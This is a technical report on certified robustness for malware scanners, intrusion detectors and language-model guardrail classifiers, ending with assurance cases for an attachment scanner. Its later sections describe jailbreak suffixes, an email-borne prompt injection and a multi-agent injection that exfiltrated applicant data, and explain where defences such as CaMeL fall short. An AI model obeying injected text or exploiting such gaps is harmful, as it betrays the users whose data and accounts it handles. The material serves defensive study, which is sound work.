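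*DRMD* (2025) lists three rules for a fair test: all training files must be older than the test files, all test files must come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic. LAMDA deliberately breaks the last rule by aiming for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), violations of such rules invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. It adds that a dataset collected at one moment can't show drift, however researchers split it. Verified robust accuracy likewise describes only the period that the test files came from.

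### Intrusion detectors and unfamiliar attacks

Intrusion detectors can fail on attacks that are new to them even if no time has passed. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) reports tests of detectors on harmless traffic from their home network and attacks from both that network and others. For denial-of-service attacks, which overload a target, F1 scores fell from 0.999 to 0.494 for detectors trained on the IDS18 dataset and from 0.985 to 0.407 for those trained on the NB15 dataset.

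Scores for detectors trained on a third dataset, DDOS19, fell only from 0.999 to 0.995. DDOS19 contains 18 kinds of denial-of-service attack, compared with five in IDS18 and one in NB15, so variety in the training data probably helps a lot.

The researchers also made the test easier than real use by choosing, for each unfamiliar attack, the detector that did best on a labelled sample of that attack. An operator facing an unknown attack has no such sample. The researchers did not measure how moving a detector to a new network affects false alarms, and they advise against such a move.

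Adding the other networks' attacks to the training data raised nearly all the scores above 0.97. But the researchers warn that the detectors may have learned to recognise the network where an attack was recorded rather than the attack itself. To rule this out, a network's owner would have to run the attack on that network.

### Benchmarks that are too easy

The near-perfect starting scores are doubtful. Flood examined seven standard intrusion datasets and found signs of poor design in all of them, such as attacks on closed ports and millions of near-duplicate flows.

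In the popular CIC IDS 2017 dataset, every denial-of-service attack targets the same web page. About 97% of these flows therefore receive almost exactly 11,595 bytes in reply, and no harmless flow does. LUCID, a published detector, uses 100 features to find these attacks. Flood matched its F1 score of 0.997 with three features, and got a perfect score after removing failed connections. A detector that had learned this reply size could be certified as robust on nearly every attack in the test set and still miss the same attack on a different page.

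In another dataset, UNSW-NB15, the network protocol and a counter that limits how far a packet can travel are enough to separate malicious from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy, although neither is related to how the attacks work. Changing these two features and the recorded round-trip times of packets got every attack past every model Flood tested, whereas a sophisticated published attack was much less successful when transferred from one model to another.

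Flood also reviewed 38 papers, mostly from leading conferences, that used these datasets. Almost all used data with wrong or unclear labels, and only a few showed signs that anyone had inspected the raw packets. These problems also affect verified robust accuracy measured on such data, because a verifier does not check whether the labels and features are correct.

### From certificates to a failure rate

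Engineers who assess ordinary software start from its operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. A fault that affects one input in a billion matters less than one that affects one in a hundred. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combined this idea with evidence about robustness. They estimate the probability $\lambda$ that a classifier gets the next input wrong:

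1. Divide the input space into $m$ cells, each small enough that all inputs in it should have the same label.
2. Estimate the probability $p_i$ that the next input falls in cell $i$. The method places a smooth bump on every input recorded so far and adds up the bumps.
3. Estimate the failure rate $\lambda_i$ in each cell by drawing random inputs from it and counting how many the classifier gets wrong.
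4. Add up the products:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \lambda_i.$$

Step 3 needs the correct label for each cell. If the cell contains labelled data, the method uses that label, or sets the failure rate to 1 if the labels conflict. If the cell is empty, the method uses the label the classifier predicts most often there, so it could miss a region where the classifier is mostly wrong.

In a longer paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the method on points in a square. They use 62,500 cells, which take 0.04 seconds each and about 42 minutes in total, and estimate a failure rate of 0.49%. They also give an upper limit of 0.49% at 97.5% confidence, but the variance printed beside it implies a limit of about 0.88%. The column headed "variance" may contain standard deviations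 instead.

A proof can replace the random sampling in a cell. If a verifier proves that the classifier gives the correct label throughout the cell, the failure rate there is zero. If the proof covers only 80% of the cell, the failure rate is at most 20%, provided inputs are spread evenly within the cell.

Partial coverage helps much less when there are many features. A certified box 80% as wide as a cell along each feature covers 64% of the cell with two features, but only about 0.01% with 40. The number of cells also grows quickly, since even 40 yes-or-no features give about a trillion combinations. For photographs, Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers to estimate the profile, and test only a sample of cells. One cell takes 6.74 seconds on CIFAR-10, so 10,000 cells would take about 19 hours.

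The method also assumes that inputs with different labels lie some distance apart. This seems to be true of photographs of different objects, but malware authors try to make malicious files resemble harmless ones. A malicious spreadsheet and a harmless one can have the same size and number of macros, in which case the two-feature scanner cannot separate them, however small its cells are.

### When attackers choose the profile

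Suppose a scanner's input space has only three cells. The table shows how the failure rate changes when an attacker floods the server with the kind of file the classifier handles worst.

| Kind of file | Failure rate | Normal share | Product | Share under attack | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary documents | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Documents with macros | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
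| Heavily padded files | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.00599 | 1 | 0.15205 |

The failure rate rises from 0.6% to 15%, although the classifier and all its certificates are unchanged. If the attacker sent only padded files, the rate would reach 50%. The 50% figure assumes that the attacker picks padded files at random. An attacker who can test files in advance would send only the half that the classifier gets wrong, and all of them would succeed.

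A reliability figure therefore describes a classifier and a particular set of senders. It can support a claim about false alarms on harmless mail, because people who send invoices aren't looking for the scanner's mistakes. For malicious mail, only a cell with a zero failure rate is unaffected by a change in the profile, because zero times any probability is zero. A proof can establish that zero rate and testing can't, but attackers can still use the cells that have no proof.

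The profile can also mislead people choosing what to test. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) recommends searching for adversarial examples that the system is likely to meet, because finding very rare ones does little to improve reliability. That makes sense for a robot's camera, but an attacker can make a rare failure common on a mail server.

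Dong and colleagues suggest continuously re-estimating the profile from live data and raising an alarm when it changes suddenly. This would detect the flood in the table only after many of the files had arrived, and it would probably miss one carefully made file sent to one person.

### Certifying each file as it arrives

A scanner can calculate a certificate for every incoming file and deliver only those it classifies as benign with a certified radius of at least $r$. It sends files classified as benign with a smaller radius to a slower check, such as running them in a sandbox. No one can then take a file that the classifier would have caught, change it by $r$ or less, and have it delivered without the slower check. The guarantee doesn't depend on a test set, so it also applies to new files.

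In the two-feature scanner, the malicious file at $(1, 0.5)$ reaches the threshold when each feature moves by 0.3. If the scanner delivers only files with a radius of at least 0.3, the attacker has to move each feature by 0.6, to $(0.4, 1.1)$. This makes evasion harder, but only slightly for an attacker who can pad files freely. The rule also doesn't stop new malware that the classifier confidently labels benign.

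Calculating a certificate can be quick. The verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues takes about 8 milliseconds per input, although randomized smoothing may need a thousand runs of the classifier. The slower check on uncertified files is likely to take more computing time. In the study of Windows programs by Robinette and colleagues, up to 6% of files had no certificate when every feature could change by 0.01% of its range, and 66% to 81% had none at 0.1%. If a mail server received a million similar files a day and a sandbox took one minute to check each uncertified file, the server would need up to 42 sandboxes running continuously at 0.01%, and roughly 460 to 560 at 0.1%.

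An attacker could also send large numbers of uncertifiable files to overload the sandboxes. The scanner would then have to hold mail, because delivering files after a timeout would void the guarantee.

### Proving it again after an update

A vendor that retrains the classifier has to redo every proof for the new weights. Flood and colleagues measured how long this takes for one rule about normal web traffic, using networks of eight sizes. It took 41 seconds with about 44,000 parameters, 15 minutes with 733,000 and 94 minutes with 1.75 million. The largest network had 65 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 480 times as long. A vendor that retrains weekly could verify any of these networks in time, but one that updates every hour would need a smaller network. Nobody had to rewrite the rule for the larger networks.

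A new proof of an old rule doesn't help if attacks have changed, and retraining to keep up with new malware can leave a detector easy to evade. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares several training methods over three years of malware. Its F1 scores, averaged over time, are out of 100:

- With active learning, in which analysts label selected new files for retraining, the score was 49.8, but an attack with full knowledge of the model still succeeded 98.2% of the time.
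- Adversarial training cut the attack's success almost to zero, but the score was only 29.5.
- A method called RAL, which adapts to new files while maintaining robustness, reached 49.0 and held the attack to 0.6%.

The last result is encouraging, but a score of 49 is still poor, and none of these figures is a formal guarantee. The attacks also did not change after their training period, so an attacker who adapted to each new model might do better.

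Retraining also lets attackers influence the classifier, since some of the new training files come from them. The cross-evaluation study cites an experiment in which corrupting 5% of the training data raised the false positive rate fivefold.

A vendor that can't wait for a new proof could run the old certified classifier alongside the new one and quarantine whatever either one flags. The old certificates would still hold for the pair, but the pair would produce both classifiers' false alarms.

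### Monitoring for drift

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes several tools that look for drift. Transcend and Transcendent withhold low-confidence verdicts, while CADE detects files that differ from the training data and explains the differences. These tools can show that a robustness claim needs review, but a malware author who imitates harmless files is trying to produce inputs the tools would accept.

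CADE also shows how hard it is to test such tools. Its original evaluation on intrusion data let it use timestamps, and each attack in that dataset took place within a short period. When Flood removed the timestamps, CADE's F1 score on one unfamiliar class, Infiltration, fell from 0.9999 to 0.0537. On a corrected version of the dataset, again without timestamps, it scored 0.9964 on the same class but 0 on attempts to guess passwords. CADE may therefore detect some new attacks very well and miss others completely.

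A more dependable check is to thoroughly analyse a random sample of delivered attachments. If one in a thousand is malicious, a sample of 3,000 attachments has a 95% chance of containing at least one. This would reveal the kind of decline seen in LAMDA, which did not show up in the number of false alarms. It works only if the analysis recognises malware that the scanner missed.

### An expiry date for the claim

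Testing and monitoring can also determine how long a claim should last. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, add the chance that a system meets inputs outside the conditions it was tested for. Let $p$ be an upper limit on the failure rate from testing, and $q(t)$ the probability that an input at time $t$ is out of scope. They count every out-of-scope input as a failure, so the total is at most

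$$p\,(1 - q(t)) + q(t).$$

The paper's example is a car that recognises stop signs on German roads. The car may cross into France, or the signs may get a new design, so $q(t)$ grows. If the system may miss at most 0.2% of signs and $q(t)$ has reached 0.05%, testing has to show a failure rate of about 0.15% or less.

The same formula gives an expiry date for the scanner's guarantee. Suppose the vendor promises a failure rate of at most 1%, and that the 0.6% in the earlier example is an upper limit from testing. The guarantee then holds as long as no more than about 0.4% of mail is out of scope. If that share starts at zero and grows by 0.1 percentage points a month, the guarantee expires after four months. The vendor could estimate the growth rate from how quickly its earlier models declined, although Kläs and colleagues note that determining $q(t)$ usually takes expert judgement as well as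 statistics.

Under attack, $q(t)$ can rise suddenly. When Skylight Cyber published its method for getting malware past Cylance, anyone who read the article could try it the same day. A security claim should therefore expire on its stated date or as soon as someone demonstrates a working evasion outside the proved set, whichever comes first.

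## Can the filters that guard language models be given such guarantees?

Companies that offer language models often run a second model, called a guardrail classifier, to block prompts and answers that look harmful. The classifier faces the same kind of opponent as a malware scanner, since people who want a harmful answer can rewrite their prompt as often as they like. Researchers have proved some properties of such filters, but the proofs cover only limited edits or a small part of the classifier. When a language model can take actions, such as reading and sending mail, engineers can get a more useful guarantee by limiting what the text it reads can make it do.

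### Why sentences have no small changes

A sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The smallest possible edit swaps, adds or removes a character. A small edit such as adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning, while a large one may leave it unchanged. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that must by law disclose that it is a machine. It has to recognise "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as the same question, although they share almost no words.

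Text classifiers convert each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and their designers hope that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same label to every point in a box around one embedding. But most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, and many rephrasings fall outside it, so the embedding gap is at least as wide for text as for files.

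Casadio and colleagues measured this on questions about whether a chatbot is a robot and on medical questions. They made about 42 variants of each robot question and 11 of each medical one by misspelling, reordering or rewording it, and counted how many fell inside the boxes. The table gives the percentages for a network with ordinary training.

| Boxes | Robot: boxes proved | Robot: variants inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: variants inside |
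|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each question | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cube ten times as wide | 0 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Box drawn around variants of each question | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

Judged only by the share proved, the tiny cubes look excellent, but on the medical data they contain just 10 of 11,209 variants. Boxes drawn around variants work better, though the table's counts include variants in boxes the verifier could not prove. With special training and a stronger verifier, the proved boxes contained 21.65% of the robot variants and 70.6% of the medical ones.

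Some variants also had the wrong meaning. Two people checked a language model's rewordings of the robot questions and judged that 20% and 24% of them no longer deserved the same label. In a few cases a proved box contained an unrelated sentence, such as "You a chump".

The proofs cover a network with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, but not the much larger language model that produces the embeddings. Casadio and colleagues suggest putting a small verified filter like this in front of a chatbot to send sensitive questions to a rule-based system. That makes sense for people who sincerely want to know whether they are talking to a machine, but people trying to get past the filter will look for wordings outside the boxes.

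### Checking the last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied verification to guardrail classifiers themselves. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the final layer of each. The rest of the network turns a text into a vector $x$, and the final layer computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ is a rising curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

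They ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting vectors. If coordinate $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in a box, the lowest weighted sum is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

The box passes if $\sigma(z_{\min}) > \tau$. The interval arithmetic used earlier for the two-feature scanner gives $z_{\min}$, and the minimum is exact here because there is only one layer.

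Suppose $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, so the classifier flags a text when its weighted sum, including $b$, is above 0. Three toxic texts have vectors $(1, 0.5)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$. Their sums are 0.5, 1 and 4, so the classifier flags all of them. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 2 in the second. Its worst point is $(1, 2)$, where the sum is $2 - 2 - 1 = -1$. The score there is 0.27, which is below $\tau$, so the box fails even though the classifier flags all three texts.

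Kezins and colleagues tried one large box per classifier and several smaller boxes around clusters of texts, at two thresholds. They also rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly. Every arrangement contained a violation. They call these violations "safety holes", but they cannot turn a violating point back into text, and there may be no prompt that produces it.

They therefore checked the original texts and found that the classifiers missed some. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. These misses are a real weakness, but they also mean that the large boxes had to fail, because a box around all 10,000 texts contains the ones that the classifier misses. An ordinary test would have produced the same result and also identified the missed texts.

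Tighter shapes would not add much either, because a weighted sum over the smallest convex shape around a set of points is always lowest at one of those points. Any further violations in a box lie in the extra space outside that shape, and nobody knows whether prompts can reach it.

### Coverage estimates

Kezins and colleagues also modelled the toxic vectors as one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds. For a single cloud, the weighted sums follow a normal distribution with some mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the estimated share above the threshold is

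$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sigma^{-1}(\tau) - m}{s}\right).$$

For example, coverage is 84% when $\tau = 0.5$ and $m = s = 1.5$. The table compares the estimates with results from ordinary tests on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. At the lower threshold, the classifier catches all 100 toxic texts.

| Classifier | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Estimated coverage | Coverage, lower threshold | Harmless texts flagged, lower threshold |
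|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 25% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama | 100% | 3% | 80% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 86% | 6% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the normal threshold but did worst in the tests, while Llama did best by far. The estimates therefore probably depend as much on how well a bell curve fits the vectors as on how good the classifier is. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts each classifier flags would answer the same question without assuming a bell curve. BERT improves from 55% to 100%, but it then flags 59 of 100 harmless texts.

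Coverage is an average over texts like those in the collection, so it has the same weakness as a mail scanner's failure rate. An attacker would look for texts that are not covered.

### Harmful prompts outside the region

Even a box that passed would protect little. In the two-dimensional example, a box around only $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$ passes because the sum is never below 1 inside it. If an attacker rewords the text at $(3, 1)$ and its vector moves to $(0.5, 1)$, the sum falls to $-1$ and the filter lets the text through. The certificate remains true because the new vector is outside the box.

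The proof leaves out all the earlier layers, so it doesn't limit how far a rewording can move the vector. This seems a more serious problem than the violations. When Kezins and colleagues drew the large box for Llama from 9,900 toxic texts, it contained only 23% of another 100. They also acknowledge that harms missing from the collection, such as privacy violations, get no certificate.

Verifying the earlier layers would be much harder. Guardrail classifiers are usually transformers, and even the winner of the 2026 verification competition left many properties undecided on transformers with about 70,000 parameters, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion.

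### Erasing what the attacker added

One way around this problem is to treat the whole classifier as a black box. Many attacks on language models append a meaningless-looking string to a harmful request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then again with the last token (a word or piece of a word) removed, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt.

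If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a request that the filter recognises as harmful, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system blocks the prompt. This proof holds for any filter and any appended text within that limit. The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on undisguised harmful requests.

That rate was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2. A smaller filter, based on DistilBERT, caught all 120 of its test requests, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 97.5%. Without erase-and-check, an attack that appended 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

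The defence can also block harmless prompts. A few deletions turn "How do I kill a Python process?" into "How do I kill a", which the filter may flag as harmful. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training the DistilBERT filter on shortened harmless prompts, and the system accepted 98% of harmless prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, because the system then has to try every combination of deletions. Trying all deletions of up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on a data-centre graphics processor. With the same limit, a 200-token prompt would have more than 80 billion shortened versions.

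The guarantee is still one of the more useful ones for text, because attackers do append strings to their requests. But it doesn't cover reworded requests, or requests that the filter misses even when nothing is appended.

### Certificates that count edits

Earlier verification of text classifiers mostly concerned swapped words in film reviews and news stories. Casadio and colleagues list nine such methods based on bounds and seven based on randomized smoothing. The bound-based methods were applied to networks of roughly 100,000 to a million parameters, while randomized smoothing scales to much larger models.

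Certificates for arbitrary edits tend to cover only a few edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much one edit can change a classifier's scores. On a set of news articles, the verified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

Smoothing methods differ in how they count edits. *CluCERT* (2025) counts changed words, while *AdaptDel* (2025) covers insertions, deletions and replacements. *AdaptDel* does this by deleting parts of the text at random, as Huang and colleagues did with malware. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the same bound as their malware certificate.

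*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies smoothing to a guardrail's choice between "safe" and "harmful". It votes over random samples of $k$ of the prompt's $N$ meaningful tokens. If an attacker edits $R$ of them, the chance that a sample contains none of the edits is

$$P = \binom{N-R}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

The edits can affect a share $1 - P$ of the votes, so the winning label needs a lead of more than $2(1 - P)$ to be safe. The paper's printed condition requires only a lead of more than $1 - 2P$, which is too weak. With $N = 10$, $k = 5$ and $R = 1$, $P$ is one half, so any majority would count as certified under that condition. Suppose the filter flags every sample that contains one particular word, and a fifth of the others. It flags 60% of the samples, but if the attacker replaces that word, it flags only 20% and the verdict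 changes.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because the attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but a new attack designed to survive random character changes could make the estimate wrong.

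All of these certificates hold only up to a limited number of edits, and an attacker has little reason to stay within that limit because nobody compares a prompt with an original. Kumar and colleagues point out that the added text can be longer than the request.

### Limiting what text can make an agent do

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that defences that rely on a model's learned behaviour generally offer no hard guarantee, and that attackers who adapt to them have often broken them. Another approach is to assume that malicious text will fool the model and to limit the consequences.

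Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's mail, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward all invoices to a stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack through text that the model reads while doing its job. A guardrail classifier would have to recognise the instruction. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead prevents the instruction from adding an action. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *CaMeLoT*:

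1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that contains every action the task may need.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the mail. It can't use any tools and only returns values, such as a summary or an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter applies security policies that use these records to allow or refuse it.

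Peters-Gill and colleagues call the central property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Even if the message about invoices completely fools the quarantined model, the program has no step that forwards mail. This property holds for any text an attacker could write, so it is much closer to the seL4 kernel's guarantee than a certificate around one prompt is.

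The attacker can still change the values that go into planned actions. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. Anyone who can post in the channel can supply a false address. A policy that allows only trusted recipients stops this attack, but it also stops the agent from sending the message when the address is genuine.

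Such refusals make the agent less useful. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. CaMeL completed 49. Both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked another 17, although there was no attack. Another 22 failed under both systems because the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted. A better model would probably reduce these failures.

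### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gets data from a database agent and passes it to a notification agent, with CaMeL protecting each one. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The system sent Julie the summary and also emailed the data to the outside address.

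The first two agents followed their plans correctly. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The notification agent therefore wrote its program from input that included the planted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data, assuming users can ask agents to pass on what they find.

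Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 attempts per model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
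| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. The proof therefore supports CaMeL more strongly than these averages do, since it also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

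On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to write its program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step, as an ordinary agent can, when a result showed that the task needed one.

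### Checking the plan before it runs

Because CaMeL's plan is a program, a verifier can check it before the agent acts. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and checks rules about the order of actions on every path. It assumes a loop can run any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan but should not miss a violation because of a loop. If a plan breaks a rule, the tool returns an example of the violation that the model can use to repair the plan.

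CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo security policies in this way. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans in a test based on a security team's work, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

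One of those rules shows that the wording still matters. Its description demands human approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network. The formula is roughly

$$\text{always}\,(\text{isolate computer} \Rightarrow \text{approval requested}).$$

A plan that requests approval and then isolates the computer without waiting for an answer satisfies this formula. The proof therefore doesn't establish what the security team wants unless the approval tool itself waits for a person to agree.

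### What CaMeL doesn't protect

CaMeL's interpreter has a known flaw. A program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the value stays "no" and may keep its "trusted" label, even though it depends on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so its current code may not always enforce the separation that their proof assumes.

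Untrusted text can also affect which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the program pays an invoice when the quarantined model marks it as valid, a forged invoice may be enough to trigger the payment. A malicious email can also make a summary false, and a user who believes the summary may then take the harmful action themselves.

CaMeL also offers no protection when the user asks for something harmful, which is the main case guardrail classifiers are for. A company worried about both kinds of attack needs both defences, but only the restrictions on the agent's actions currently come with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text.

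## How does an assurance case combine the proof with other evidence?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The evidence can include proofs, tests, inspections and monitoring. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to safety arguments in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Security cases have the same structure, but they must also account for attackers who look for mistakes in the argument.

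### The parts of a case

A case for a mail scanner would contain:

- Claims, which are statements that can be true or false. The top claim is the one the customer cares about, and subclaims support it.
- Context, such as the version of the mail server and the meaning of "malicious".
- Arguments, which explain why a claim must be true if its subclaims are.
- Evidence for the lowest subclaims.
- Defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong.

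*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides defeaters into three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as malware found in an inbox. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a bug in the verifier. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, a proof about the classifier may be correct, but it can't show that malware stays out of inboxes if the server delivers some files without scanning them.

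### What AMLAS requires of a proof

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and reports that the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

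Each safety requirement needs support from tests, formal proofs or both. The people who verify the model must be sufficiently independent of those who built it. For a formal proof, the developer must also justify in writing why the proved property captures the requirement, and show that the mathematical model behaves like the trained one. Hawkins and colleagues don't develop the argument that the two models behave alike. For a scanner, that argument would have to cover rounding, file conversion and everything else in the implementation gap.

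They also want results in terms that a safety engineer can use. They point out that showing a network is robust around one image when every pixel changes by less than 0.06 reveals little about how well it works in rain. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, similarly prefer robustness to changes in the weather over robustness to changes in contrast. A scanner vendor should therefore state its certificate in terms of macros and megabytes, and explain why the translation into those terms is right.

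AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the requirements for the whole system as given. Its definition of robustness concerns inputs that resemble the training data, with examples such as flooded roads and failed sensors. A security vendor can use the same structure but has to extend it to cover attackers.

### Which claim a robustness proof supports

Some safety engineers doubt that robustness proofs are of any use in such a case. The TIGARS project studied how to assure self-driving vehicles. Its report concluded that pointwise robustness, another name for local robustness, "fails to support or provide evidence for system robustness" (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*). Two members of the project, Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, explain that it is unclear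 which claim such a proof would support. They give three reasons:

- It is hard to define meaningful regions and changes.
- The neighbourhoods that researchers use are arbitrary.
- Nobody can list in advance all the inputs near which the classifier should keep its answer.

This is mostly right about the local certificate for the original two-feature scanner. That certificate supports only a claim about small changes to one file with ten macros.

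The best reply is that a proof only has to settle one branch of the argument, while other evidence supports the rest. Whoever writes the case breaks the top claim into subclaims until one concerns the classifier alone, then looks for a proof of that subclaim. If the subclaim is that the score never falls when the features rise, none of the three reasons applies, because attackers really do add content, there is no radius to choose, and the property holds for every input. Khlaaf and Ryan are themselves more hopeful about proofs for systems with precise specifications.

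Dong and colleagues instead use their reliability model to turn local robustness results into a failure rate for the classifier. They then connect this rate to a safety target for the whole system using a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. They argue that a developer can rarely rule out every adversarial example and usually only needs to know that such examples are rare enough. This argument makes sense for the underwater robots in their case studies, but not for a scanner under attack.

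### A case for the attachment scanner

Suppose the vendor uses the monotone version of the two-feature scanner, which scores $2a - 1$ and quarantines every spreadsheet with more than five macros. Its first draft of the top claim is:

> For four months after installation, the gateway will deliver at most one in 1,000 of the malicious Excel spreadsheets sent by criminals who rework malware that the scanner already quarantines. This claim covers spreadsheets of up to 10 megabytes and assumes that the criminals can test files on their own copy of the scanner but have no access to the vendor's or the customer's computers.

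The table gives a subclaim for the classifier and one for each premise of the security claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: the criminals only add content to the malware | Red-team exercise, in which specialists try to get malware through | They merge or encrypt the macros, which lowers the count |
| Features: added content never lowers the macro count | Proof about the extractor's code, and tests against Excel | Excel runs macros that the extractor can't find |
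| Classifier: the score never falls when the macro count rises | Proof about the classifier | The verifier has a bug |
| Software: the running program gives the same verdict as the formula | Whole-number arithmetic, and tests on the customer's machines | A converter or library changes the calculation |
| Mail system: every spreadsheet goes through the scanner, and nothing releases a quarantined one | Design review, and tests with simulated outages | The server delivers unscanned mail when the scanner times out |
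| Upkeep: the threshold, classifier, extractor and mail rules stay the same for four months | Monitoring, and digital fingerprints of the files | An administrator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms |

The argument holds only if every subclaim is true. If the criminals only add content, the macro count can't fall, so the score can't fall either. The program therefore still returns "malicious", and the mail system keeps the file in quarantine. Upkeep makes this true for the whole four months.

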